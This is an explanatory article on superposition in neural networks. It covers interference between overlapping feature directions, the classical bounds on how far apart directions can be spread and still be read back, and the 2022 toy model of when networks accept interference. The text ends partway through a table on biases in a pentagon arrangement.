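# Interference between superposed features, and how neural networks spread features apart

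## Features, directions and interference

A neural network processes an input in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron outputs one number, called its activation, so a layer with m neurons turns every input into a vector in an m-dimensional activation space. In superposition, a layer represents more properties of the input than this space has dimensions by using overlapping directions. This causes interference, meaning that a reading of one property also picks up part of the others. Most work on the subject comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, though much of the mathematics is older and comes from signal processing.

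### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, with a value for how strongly the property is present. "Is written in French" could be a feature of a language model, and "contains a curve at this angle" a feature of an image classifier. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that set much of the field's vocabulary, considers three working definitions of "feature" and does not commit firmly to any of them. The lack of a settled definition does little harm in theoretical work, where the researcher chooses the features, but it matters more in trained networks, because nobody has a list of the features they represent.

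The usual assumption is that each feature i has its own fixed vector $w_i$ in activation space, the feature direction, and that the network records the value $f_i$ by adding $f_i$ times $w_i$ to the activations. With d features the activation vector is

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i w_i .$$

The best-known evidence that features correspond to directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a language system assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as one would expect if gender and royalty each had a direction. Whether a text is in French is a complicated function of its letters, but the assumption requires only that the activations depend linearly on the feature's value.

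The assumption that each feature corresponds to a single direction does not hold for everything. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models store some quantities along curves and represent some concepts in several dimensions at once. An argument about superposition requires the assumption only for the features it covers.

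### What a readout returns

A readout is an operation that recovers feature values from h. The simplest one takes the inner product of h with $w_i$: multiply matching entries and add up the results. Let every direction have length 1. Substituting the sum for h gives

$$\langle w_i, h \rangle = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \, \langle w_i, w_j \rangle .$$

The first term is the correct value of feature i, and the rest is interference. Each other feature contributes its own value times its overlap with feature i, where the overlap is the inner product of the two directions. Overlap is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. If feature 1 is absent, feature 2 has value 1, and their overlap is 0.2, the readout for feature 1 is 0.2 instead of 0. If feature 3 is also present with value 1 and has overlap −0.3 with feature 1, the readout becomes −0.1. Contributions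 can cancel or reinforce each other, and a feature whose value is zero contributes nothing.

Perpendicular directions would remove the whole problem, but an m-dimensional space has room for at most m of them. In a plane, any third direction has to lean towards or away from at least one of the first two. Once d exceeds m, then, some features overlap. Reading along a vector other than $w_i$ can reduce the damage, but no choice of vectors clears the interference from all d linear readouts at once. (How small the overlaps can get is a separate question, and in high dimensions the answer is very small.)

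Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example in which the features are the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, and the space is a plane. The three feature directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, so each pair has overlap −1/2. Some colours then share a point. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), so no readout can tell them apart. If only colours that use at most two of the three features are allowed, no two colours share a point, but this excludes salmon pink and white.

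That restriction is a form of sparsity, the condition that each feature is zero on most inputs. Many properties of text and images are plausibly sparse, since most sentences, for example, do not mention dogs. Sparsity also leaves fewer nonzero terms in the interference sum. With 10,000 features, each active on one input in a thousand, a typical input has about ten such terms instead of thousands. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe the regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features.

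Even when sparsity makes the values recoverable in principle, they can be hard to recover. In the colour example, full yellow has red and green both at 1, but the inner products are 1/2 for red, 1/2 for green and −1 for blue. A common next step is a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Here it correctly removes the blue but leaves red and green at half strength. A sparse search, which looks for the combination of at most two features that reproduces the point, gets all three values right but takes more computation than inner products and a ReLU.

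### An early case: word senses

Sparse search on word vectors produced an early example of superposition in learned representations, some years before the toy models. An ambiguous word such as "tie", which can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act, gets a single vector. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have received if someone had labelled every occurrence with its sense by hand. Under their statistical model of how text arises, they proved that the weights depend on how often each sense occurs.

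They tested this by creating artificial ambiguous words. Throughout Wikipedia, they replaced both words in each of a set of pairs with one invented word. They then trained vectors for the invented words and compared these with the predicted sums. For GloVe, a standard embedding method, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with ten pairs and still 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary.

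To find the senses of real words, they searched for a set of directions that could be combined, a few at a time, to build every word vector. About 2,000 directions in a 300-dimensional space worked best, with at most five per word. For "tie", one direction lay near "trousers" and "blouse", and another near "scoreline" and "goalless". The method was noisy. Around 100 of the directions had no discernible meaning, and the last one or two assigned to a word were often mistakes. Still, the method found more than six directions per dimension, many with a recognisable topic. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in one of Anthropic's language models, cites this paper and work by Goh as early sources of the modern notion of superposition.

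### Two features on one line

The smallest case of superposition has two features and one dimension, and Shi and colleagues work through it in closed form. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The two features have opposite directions, W = [1, −1], so the single activation is $h = f_1 - f_2$ and the overlap is −1, the largest possible magnitude.

The readout for the first feature is ReLU(h), and for the second it is ReLU(−h). Only four inputs are possible, so a table can show everything that happens:

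| Active features | Probability | Probability at p = 0.05 | h | Readings of f₁ and f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − p)² | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| first only | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| second only | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 |
| both | p² | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The readout is exact in the first three rows. When one feature is active, its interference makes the other reading −1, and the ReLU sets that to zero. The readout fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and both readings are zero. Each reading is then off by 1, so the expected total squared error is 2p².

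The alternative is to give the whole line to the first feature and always report 0 for the second. This produces an error of 1 whenever the second feature is active, so the expected total error is p. At p = 0.05, that is 0.05, ten times the 0.005 expected from sharing, and sharing has the lower error until p reaches 1/2. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of sharing, because a network that drops a feature can report the feature's average value instead of 0. Doing so lowers the expected error of dropping to p(1 − p), or 0.0475 here, and moves the break-even point down to p = 1/3, so sharing is still better for sparse features.

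With a linear readout the advantage vanishes. The best linear guess for the first feature turns out to be p + h/2. At p = 0.05 it reports 0.55 when the first feature alone is active, −0.45 when the second alone is active, and 0.05 when h is zero. The share of variance that a linear guess explains is the squared correlation between $f_1$ and h:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f_1,h)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(h)} = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2} .$$

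The p cancels, so greater sparsity does not help. The unexplained halves of the two features' variance add up to a total error of p(1 − p), the same error as storing one feature and guessing the average of the other. The ReLU readout, by comparison, explains about 95% of each feature's variance at p = 0.05 and 99% at p = 0.01.

So sparsity alone does not make interference tolerable. With a linear readout, a single active feature is enough to cause an error, so errors occur with probability of order p. The ReLU removes these errors and leaves only those that need two active features, which occur with probability of order p². A poor score from a linear probe (a linear readout that a researcher fits to labelled examples) therefore does not show that the feature is missing from the layer.

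The p² also depends on the two features being independent. The shared line would carry both without error if they were never active together, but if they always occurred together, h would be zero on every input and carry no information. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that when features are correlated, a suitable overlap can even improve the reading.

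### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Interpretability researchers came to superposition by trying to explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a case in which researchers had the language model GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 neurons. Superposition would account for some polysemanticity, because a layer with more features than neurons must have neurons that carry more than one feature.

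The converse is false, because neurons can be polysemantic even when their features do not interfere. If feature 1 lies along the first neuron's axis and feature 2 along the second's, each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes the first neuron output $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the second $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so both neurons become polysemantic. But the two directions are still perpendicular, so their overlap is zero and a linear readout along each direction returns its feature exactly. Up to scale, the first neuron holds the same quantity as the line in the previous example, and the second holds the information that was missing there.

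Prieto and colleagues therefore formally define superposition in terms of directions rather than neurons. A set of features is in superposition if every feature overlaps with at least one other and a single readout can recover all of them to within a chosen tolerance. This definition excludes the rotated pair, whose features don't overlap, and any set of features that no single readout can recover that accurately.

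Researchers don't yet know how much of the polysemanticity in real networks comes from superposition. Polysemantic neurons turn up even in networks with dimensions to spare, although there is some reason to expect features to line up with neurons where they can. Functions such as the ReLU act on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns against inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons alone, and according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured the relative contributions of the competing explanations in a trained model. The forum post's author expects superposition to account for a substantial fraction of polysemanticity, but admits to having no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real network.

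The difference matters to interpretability researchers because they hope to explain a network by splitting it into parts that each have one meaning. Under superposition, single neurons cannot all be those parts. A change of coordinates recovers every feature if the features are merely rotated, but not if they outnumber the dimensions. In that case, researchers have to estimate a larger set of overlapping directions, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large set.

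Neurons may still be more usable as features than people often think. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied word senses, report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron) provide as sparse a feature basis as sparse autoencoders do.

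## How far apart directions can be spread, and what can still be read back

Geometers and communications engineers have long studied how small the overlaps can be when features outnumber dimensions, and most of the answers date from 1955 to 2006. How much overlap is tolerable depends on how the features are read out. The readout closest to what a neural network does is a single linear map, and that case got a nearly complete answer only in 2026. Feature directions below have length 1 unless stated otherwise.

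### The least total overlap

The Gram matrix is the d × d table whose entry in row i and column j is the overlap $\langle w_i, w_j \rangle$. The total squared overlap is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, which counts each pair twice. Each feature can be read out by taking the inner product of the activations with its direction. If the feature values are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, this readout's expected squared error, summed over all features, equals the total squared overlap.

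Two properties of the Gram matrix put a floor under the total. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes) add up to d. And since the directions lie in m dimensions, at most m of the eigenvalues differ from zero, and none is negative. The squares of all the entries add up to the same number as the squares of the eigenvalues. If m numbers have a fixed sum d, the sum of their squares is smallest when each equals d/m, which gives $m(d/m)^2 = d^2/m$. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves

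$$\sum_{i \neq j} \langle w_i, w_j \rangle^2 \;\geq\; \frac{d^2}{m} - d \;=\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m} .$$

A set of directions attains this minimum exactly when all m eigenvalues equal d/m. Such a set is called a unit-norm tight frame. It covers the space evenly, in the sense that the squared inner products of any unit vector with the d directions add up to d/m. *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) gives the same theorem in terms of the "frame potential", which includes the diagonal terms and so has the minimum d²/m. Such frames exist for every d ≥ m, so the minimum can always be attained.

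Several arrangements of features can often reach the minimum total squared overlap, but some of them are bad. For example, four features can lie in a plane with two pointing the same way along the horizontal axis and two pointing the same way along the vertical axis. The total squared overlap is then 4, the minimum, but no readout can distinguish between two features that share a direction.

### The worst pair

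That example is a reason to look at the largest overlap as well as the total. There are d(d − 1) entries off the diagonal, and the largest of their squares is at least as big as the average. Dividing the minimum total by d(d − 1) and taking the square root gives the bound that Welch published in 1974:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |\langle w_i, w_j \rangle| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}} .$$

Equality requires a tight frame in which all pairs have the same absolute overlap, known as an equiangular tight frame.

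Five directions arranged as a regular pentagon in the plane reach the minimum total squared overlap but not the Welch bound on the worst absolute overlap. Each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with overlap 0.31, and two directions further away at 144 degrees, with overlap −0.81. The squares of these four overlaps add up to 1.5, so the total over all five directions is 7.5, which equals the minimum, 5 × 3/2. The worst absolute overlap is 0.81, while the Welch bound is √(3/8), or 0.61.

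The pentagon is still the best arrangement of five directions by this measure. Reaching 0.61 would require five lines that all meet at equal angles, and a plane has room for at most three. When five lines are spread evenly in a plane, neighboring lines are 36 degrees apart, and the cosine of 36 degrees is 0.81.

When d is much larger than m, the Welch bound is close to $1/\sqrt{m}$, as the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes. For m = 4,096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016. The bound never rises above $1/\sqrt{m}$ however many features there are, so it is too low when d is very large. According to *Frame Coherence and Sparse Signal Processing* (2011), no arrangement attains it once d exceeds m². The paper also gives a stronger bound for real-valued directions. For instance, if the number of directions grows as $3^m$, the worst overlap cannot stay below 1/2 as m increases.

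The pentagon also shows how little a linear readout gains from spreading features out. With uncorrelated features of variance 1, reading each feature by its inner product gives a total expected squared error of 7.5. For d features in m dimensions, multiplying every reading by m/d (here 2/5) reduces the error to 3, and Shi and colleagues show that no linear readout of such features can have an error below d − m. A network would get the same error of 3 by storing two features exactly and always reporting the mean of the other three. So the conclusion from two features on one line holds generally for features of this kind, and superposition with a linear readout has no advantage in average squared error over dropping features.

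### Absolute overlap and positive overlap

The Welch bound treats an overlap of −0.8 as being as bad as one of 0.8. This suits a linear readout, or feature values that can be positive or negative. If feature values are never negative and a ReLU follows the inner products, negative overlap does less harm, as with the two features on one line. When a single feature is active, only positive overlap produces a false reading.

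So "as far apart as possible" can mean two things. Minimising absolute overlap is a problem about lines, since reversing a direction changes nothing. Minimising positive overlap is a problem about points on a sphere, where the opposite point is the best place to be. Four directions in a plane are enough to separate the two:

| Directions, in degrees | Total squared overlap | Worst absolute overlap | Greatest positive overlap |
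|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 90, 90 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 90, 180, 270 | 4 | 1 | none |
| 0, 45, 90, 135 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

All three arrangements are tight frames. The square in the middle row consists of two antipodal pairs and is ideal for a ReLU readout when one feature is active at a time. The fan in the last row has the smallest worst-case absolute overlap possible for four directions in a plane, but every active feature produces a false reading of 0.71 on at least one neighbour that a plain ReLU does not remove.

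For up to m + 1 directions, the simplex, in which all pairs have the same negative overlap, makes the greatest overlap as small as possible. Three directions form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. *Packing, coding, and ground states* (Cohn, 2016) gives a one-step proof. The squared length of the sum of all d directions cannot be negative. It equals d plus the sum of the overlaps, counting each pair twice, so the overlaps add up to at least −d. There are d(d − 1) of them, so their average is at least −1/(d − 1). The greatest overlap cannot be below the average, and it equals −1/(d − 1) only if all overlaps are the same. With exactly m + 1 directions, the simplex is also a tight frame and attains the Welch bound, so it is the best arrangement by every measure discussed so far.

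Rankin proved in 1955 that m + 2 or more directions in m dimensions always include a pair whose overlap is zero or positive, and that up to 2m directions can avoid positive overlap. Placing two opposite directions along each of m perpendicular axes gives a set of 2m. In three dimensions, these directions point to the six corners of an octahedron.

A short argument shows why 2m is the limit. Suppose that no two directions overlap positively. Pick one of them, w, and remove from each of the others its component along w. If u and v are two of the others, the inner product of what remains of them is

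$$\langle u, v \rangle - \langle u, w \rangle \langle v, w \rangle .$$

Both overlaps with w are zero or negative, so their product is zero or positive, and subtracting it cannot raise the overlap between the two directions. The parts that remain therefore have no positive overlap with each other either, and they lie in m − 1 dimensions. Of the other directions, only −w is reduced to zero. Each dimension therefore accounts for at most two directions, w and −w, so there are at most 2m in total.

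Cox, King and colleagues (2020), in *Uniquely optimal codes of low complexity are symmetric*, prove that any set of m + 2 to 2m directions without positive overlap splits into groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces. Each group has one more direction than its subspace has dimensions, except possibly one leftover group, which has equally many. At 2m directions, every group must be an antipodal pair, so the arrangement is unique up to rotation and reflection. From m + 2 to 2m − 1, there is some freedom in the arrangement. Trained toy models often settle into perpendicular groups of this kind.

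Five directions in three dimensions can form an octahedron with a corner missing or a triangular bipyramid, which has an antipodal pair at the poles and three directions on the equator, 120 degrees apart. Both have a greatest overlap of zero, so they are equally good by Rankin's criterion.

The Thomson problem gives a criterion that does distinguish the bipyramid from the incomplete octahedron. In 1904 the physicist J. J. Thomson asked how electrons on a sphere would arrange themselves if they repelled one another. Each pair contributes an energy of 1 divided by the distance between them, and the aim is to minimise the sum. The bipyramid is the solution for five charges, with an energy of 6.47 compared with 6.66 for the incomplete octahedron. The solution is a triangle for three charges, a tetrahedron for four, an octahedron for six and a twisted cube called the square antiprism for eight.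 Researchers often compare the shapes in trained toy models with these. However, an arrangement with the lowest Thomson energy may not have the lowest total squared overlap, which counts opposite directions the same as identical ones. For five directions in three dimensions, the lowest possible total is 3.33, whereas the bipyramid has 3.5 and the incomplete octahedron has 4.

Few exact answers are known for more than 2m directions. The circle is an exception, because evenly spaced points are always best. Cox and colleagues report that there is no dimension above two in which explicit best arrangements are known, or even conjectured, for infinitely many values of d. *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds* (2024) shows a highly symmetric arrangement of 180 points on an ordinary sphere that is only conjectured to be the best.

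### Exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions

If small overlaps are acceptable, random directions work well in high dimensions, so the exact optimum isn't needed. A coin toss can set each of a direction's m coordinates to $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$. The overlap of two such directions is the average of m random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size is $1/\sqrt{m}$. Much larger overlaps are very rare, since Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, implies that the probability of the absolute overlap exceeding a tolerance μ is at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$.

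For m = 4,096 and μ = 0.1, the exponent is −20.48, so a given pair exceeds the tolerance with probability at most 2.6 in a billion. A set of 28,000 random directions has about 392 million pairs, so the expected number of pairs that exceed the tolerance is less than one. Some set of 28,000 directions must therefore have no such pairs. That set has almost seven times as many directions as the 4,096 that can all be perpendicular to each other.

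Far more directions fit if we delete some of those that overlap too much. Among 390 million randomly drawn directions, at most about 194 million pairs, on average, have an overlap above 0.1. Deleting one direction from each of these pairs leaves about 196 million directions, or about 48,000 per dimension, with no overlap above 0.1.

The same calculation for other values gives roughly $\tfrac{1}{4}e^{m\mu^2/2}$ directions. For a fixed tolerance, this number grows exponentially with the width of the layer. This is the usual argument that a network has room for an enormous number of features. But the formula is sensitive to the tolerance. At μ = 0.05, it guarantees only about 40 directions in 4,096 dimensions, far fewer than the 4,096 perpendicular directions that fit anyway.

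The classical form of this result is a lemma that Johnson and Lindenstrauss published in 1984. They showed that, for a fixed accuracy, any d points can be mapped into a space whose dimension is of order log d while all distances between them stay nearly the same. Mapping d perpendicular directions this way gives d nearly perpendicular directions in a much smaller space.

Even when each pair of directions overlaps only slightly, the sum of the squared overlaps has a minimum. With 196 million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the squared overlaps of a typical direction with all the others add up to about 48,000. If every feature were active at once, this much interference would make it impossible to read any of them. Reading features back therefore depends on k, the number of features active at the same time, as well as on having room for their directions.

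### Reading back k features with a sparse search

The theory of recovering a sparse list of values from a few measurements is called compressed sensing. Candès, Romberg and Tao, and independently Donoho, established its central results in 2006. In the terms used here, suppose that at most k of the d feature values are nonzero. Then a width of order

$$k \log (d/k)$$

is enough to recover every such input exactly, provided that the feature directions are suitable. Random directions are, with high probability.

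Many lists of feature values would produce the same activation vector h. The recovery method, called basis pursuit, picks the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This favours lists with many zeros, and a computer can do it efficiently without trying every combination of active features.

Suppose two different inputs, each with at most k active features, produce the same h. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero values and maps to zero. Recovery is therefore impossible if some set of 2k or fewer directions can cancel in this way. The usual guarantee requires a stronger property called restricted isometry, which means that the map from features to activations roughly preserves the length of every sparse list of values. This property also keeps the answer close to correct when the activations contain some noise.

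Elhage and colleagues use this theory to put an upper bound on what their toy model can do. The model has to read features back with one linear map and a ReLU, which is much less computation than a compressed sensing algorithm may use. So if no algorithm can recover the features at a given width, the toy model can't either.

### Reading back k features with one linear map

A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a nonlinear function to it. The next layer can therefore perform a single linear readout without any search. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how much width linear readout requires.

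Their setting allows the feature directions and the readout vectors to be different, so let the columns of W be the directions and the columns of V the readout vectors. Feature values lie between −1 and 1, and at most k of them are nonzero. The readout succeeds if every reading is within ε of the correct value on every such input. Let m* be the smallest width at which some choice of W and V succeeds. Then

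$$c_\varepsilon \, \frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{d}{k} \;\leq\; m^* \;\leq\; C \, \frac{k^2 \log d}{\varepsilon^2} ,$$

where C is a constant and $c_\varepsilon$ depends only on ε. With the other quantities fixed, the required width is nearly quadratic in k, whereas for a sparse search it is nearly linear. The number of features can still grow exponentially with the width in both cases.

The lower bound holds only when the tolerance ε is above $\sqrt{5}\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.07 for ten active features out of a million, and below 1, since a readout that always returns 0 is never off by more than 1. Shi and colleagues state the result more narrowly, for ε below 1/2, k growing no faster than log d, and sufficiently large d.

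The upper bound follows from the random directions above. We choose them so that every overlap is below ε/k, and use each direction as its own readout vector. At most k active features contribute interference, each by less than ε/k, so the total stays below ε. An overlap of ε/k requires a width of order k²/ε² times log d, which explains the square in the bound.

The lower bound is harder, because it has to rule out every possible W and V. Consider the d × d table $V^\top W$, whose entry in row i and column j is the response of readout i to feature j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the rank of the table is at most m. The proof then goes as follows:

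1. Suppose some row has 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value. At least k of them have the same sign. Switching on those k features at full strength gives a false reading above ε, so the readout fails.
2. A theorem that Alon published in 2003 shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If m is below the claimed bound, the rank is too low for this, even in the smaller table for any d/(4k + 1) of the features. Every group of that size therefore contains a pair with a large entry.
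3. Draw a graph that joins two features whenever either interferes strongly with the other's readout. If every group of that size contains a joined pair, Turán's theorem on graphs implies that there are many joined pairs overall. On average there are enough for some row to have 2k large entries, which step 1 has already ruled out.

Adding a bias and a ReLU after the linear map does not help much. Garg and colleagues prove essentially the same lower bound for features that are either 0 or 1, even when the readout only has to place each feature on the correct side of a threshold, as long as k is below √d. The ReLU helped a great deal in the example of two features on one line, but that result was an average over inputs, whereas the theorem requires the readout to work on every input.

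Features can also be readable when their directions are nearly parallel, so the theorem constrains the directions less than one might expect. Garg and colleagues construct such a set by starting with nearly perpendicular directions and adding three times a fixed vector a to each one. To the readout vectors they add three times another fixed vector b, which is nearly perpendicular to a and to everything else. The resulting feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with one another, but only 0.1 with their own readout vectors. The readings hardly change, because the readout vectors have almost no component along a. Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's direction and another feature's readout vector, and that overlap remains small. This construction needs vectors about three times as long and a much greater width. If all the vectors have length 1 and the tolerance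 is small, each feature's direction must nearly coincide with its readout vector, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

### Every input, or most inputs

The k² comes from requiring the error to stay below ε for every input. When k random directions interfere with a reading, each contributes an error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, where m is the width. If these errors all have the same sign, they add up to $k/\sqrt{m}$, and keeping this below ε requires a width of k²/ε². Usually their signs are mixed and the sum is closer to $\sqrt{k/m}$, so a width of order k/ε² is enough.

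Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, makes this precise. Fix the set of active features first and draw all d directions at random afterwards. A width of order k log d then suffices for all d readings to be within ε with high probability. The difference is large in practice. For a million features, ten of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula in Vompa's proof gives a width of about 1,530. Garg and colleagues' random construction needs about 25,800 to cover every set of ten. With twenty active features the figures are about 3,060 and 103,000. (These are widths that the proofs show to be sufficient, and smaller ones may work.)

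| Readout | Inputs covered | Sufficient width, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse search | every input with k active features | k log(d/k) |
| One linear map, as in Garg and colleagues | every input with k active features | k² log d |
| One linear map, as in Vompa | most inputs, if directions are random | k log d |

Vompa argues that networks typically operate in the last of these regimes. That seems plausible, since a language model only has to work on text that people write, and rare failures are tolerable. But the proof assumes that directions are drawn independently of which features are active, and the paper's simulations also use random directions. Training doesn't draw directions at random, and it could make interference between features that occur together either smaller or larger than it would be with random directions.

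A network with several layers isn't limited to a single linear step either. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can implement a sparse search over several steps. Such a network could in principle store features too densely for one linear map to recover. The proof doesn't show whether trained transformers do this.

### Well-separated directions that collide

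Features cannot always be recovered from well-separated directions, even with an unlimited decoder. The triangle from the red, green and blue example is one such case. Its total squared overlap is 1.5, the minimum for three directions in a plane. Every absolute overlap is 1/2, which is the Welch bound, and every signed overlap is −1/2, the value for the simplex. No other arrangement of three directions in a plane does better on any of these measures.

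But the three directions add up to zero. If all three features have the value 1, then

$$h = w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 0 ,$$

which is also the activation vector when none of them is active. White therefore coincides with black. More generally, adding the same amount to all three values leaves h unchanged, which is why the dark red and the salmon pink shared a point.

When all three features are active, no decoder can recover the amount they have in common from the activations, and the error grows without limit as this amount increases. If the features are independent and each is active with probability 0.05, all three are active on only one input in 8,000.

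## The 2022 toy model: when a network accepts interference

The bounds on packing and readout apply to the best possible directions. They don't determine whether a network trained from random weights will learn overlapping directions at all. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a network small enough to inspect completely, using synthetic features so that they knew exactly which features the network could represent.

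### The experiment

Each input is a list f of d feature values. Every value is independently zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The list stands for the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. The toy network compresses the list into m dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) .$$

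The columns $w_i$ of W are the feature directions. Multiplying h by $W^\top$ takes the inner product of h with each direction, so this is the simplest readout from before, with a bias $b_i$ added to each reading and a ReLU at the end. Training sets W and b. The directions no longer need to have length 1, and $\|w_i\|$ is close to 1 if the network represents feature i and 0 if it drops it.

Using W for both steps makes clear which direction belongs to which feature. The forum post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* adds that $W^\top$ would recover the features exactly if the directions were perpendicular and had length 1, so it should be a reasonable readout when they are nearly perpendicular.

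The training loss is the average over inputs of

$$\sum_i I_i \, (f_i - \hat{f}_i)^2 ,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature i. It stands for how much a real task would depend on the feature. A detector for floppy ears, for instance, matters a lot to a classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version of the network, which is the same except that it has no ReLU.

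### Why the linear network doesn't use superposition

In the linear network, leaving the bias aside, the error on feature j is

$$f_j - \hat{f}_j = (1 - \|w_j\|^2) f_j - \sum_{i \neq j} \langle w_j, w_i \rangle f_i .$$

Suppose for the moment that the feature values are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The cross terms in the squared error then average to zero, and the expected loss is

$$L = \sum_i I_i (1 - \|w_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j \langle w_j, w_i \rangle^2 .$$

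Elhage and colleagues took this formula, with small changes, from a 2014 analysis of linear networks by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli. They call the first sum "feature benefit" because it shrinks as more features get a direction of length 1. The second sum, interference, is the total squared overlap weighted by importance.

Two features in one dimension show how the sums trade off. Let the importances be 1 and I, and let the squared lengths of the two directions be t and 1 − t. The loss is

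$$(1-t)^2 + I t^2 + (1+I)\,t(1-t) = (1 - t) + I t .$$

This loss is linear in t, so if one feature is more important, the minimum is at the end where that feature has the whole dimension and the other is dropped. If the features are equally important, every division gives the same loss, which is the tie between sharing and dropping described earlier for linear readouts.

At every level of sparsity, the linear network stores the m most important features and drops the rest, much as principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance. The features have a positive mean, but the bias can absorb it, and each feature has variance p/3 − p²/4. This variance multiplies the whole loss, so p doesn't affect which W is best.

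Later work on variants of the model supports this. *The Persian Rug* (2024), which gives the readout its own weights, notes that when all features are alike, the linear network's loss falls only in proportion to the width added, while the ReLU network's loss falls much faster. But the nonlinearity alone isn't enough for this improvement. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as a cube, and finds that without superposition the best loss is of the same order as in the linear case.

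### The loss with a ReLU

The ReLU makes the loss harder to write down, but grouping inputs by how many features are active helps:

$$L = (1-p)^d L_0 + p(1-p)^{d-1} L_1 + p^2(1-p)^{d-2} L_2 + \dots + p^d L_d .$$

Here $L_k$ adds up the expected losses for every possible set of k active features. When nothing is active, each reading is ReLU($b_i$), so $L_0$ only penalises positive biases. The one-active term is

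$$L_1 = \sum_i \int_0^1 I_i \left( f - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 f + b_i) \right)^2 df \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} \int_0^1 I_j \, \mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_j, w_i \rangle f + b_j)^2 \, df .$$

The two sums again correspond to feature benefit and interference, but the overlap is now inside a ReLU. With zero bias, a negative overlap adds nothing to $L_1$, however large its magnitude, as with the two features on one line.

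By Rankin's result, up to 2m unit vectors can have no positive overlap with one another, which makes $L_1$ exactly zero. If features are so sparse that two are rarely active together, a ReLU network can therefore store twice as many features as it has dimensions with almost no loss.

With five features and p = 0.05, exactly one feature is active on 20% of inputs, and two or more are active on 2%. With 20 features and the same p, the figures are 38% and 26%. So $L_1$ dominates only when pd, the average number of active features, is small. Elhage and colleagues point out that this condition is somewhat too pessimistic, because training often produces groups of features that interfere only within the group, so most pairs of active features don't interfere. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies the extreme case in which exactly one feature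 is active on every input, and derives a closed formula for the loss.

### What the bias does

When the model drops a feature, the best constant output for that feature is its average value, so the bias is positive. For features in superposition, a negative bias can remove false readings that the ReLU alone lets through.

In the regular pentagon, for example, the ReLU removes the negative interference, but a feature with value 1 still produces a false reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. A bias of −0.125 reduces this to 0.18, and removes it when the active feature's value is below 0.4. But the bias also lowers the correct reading, so a value of 1 comes out as 0.875, and any value below 0.125 comes out as zero.

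Longer directions can make up for part of this loss. The table gives $L_1$ for a pentagon of equally important features. The length and bias in the last pentagon row are close to the best combination.

| Arrangement | Squared length | Bias | Reading of a value of 1 | False reading on each neighbour | L₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
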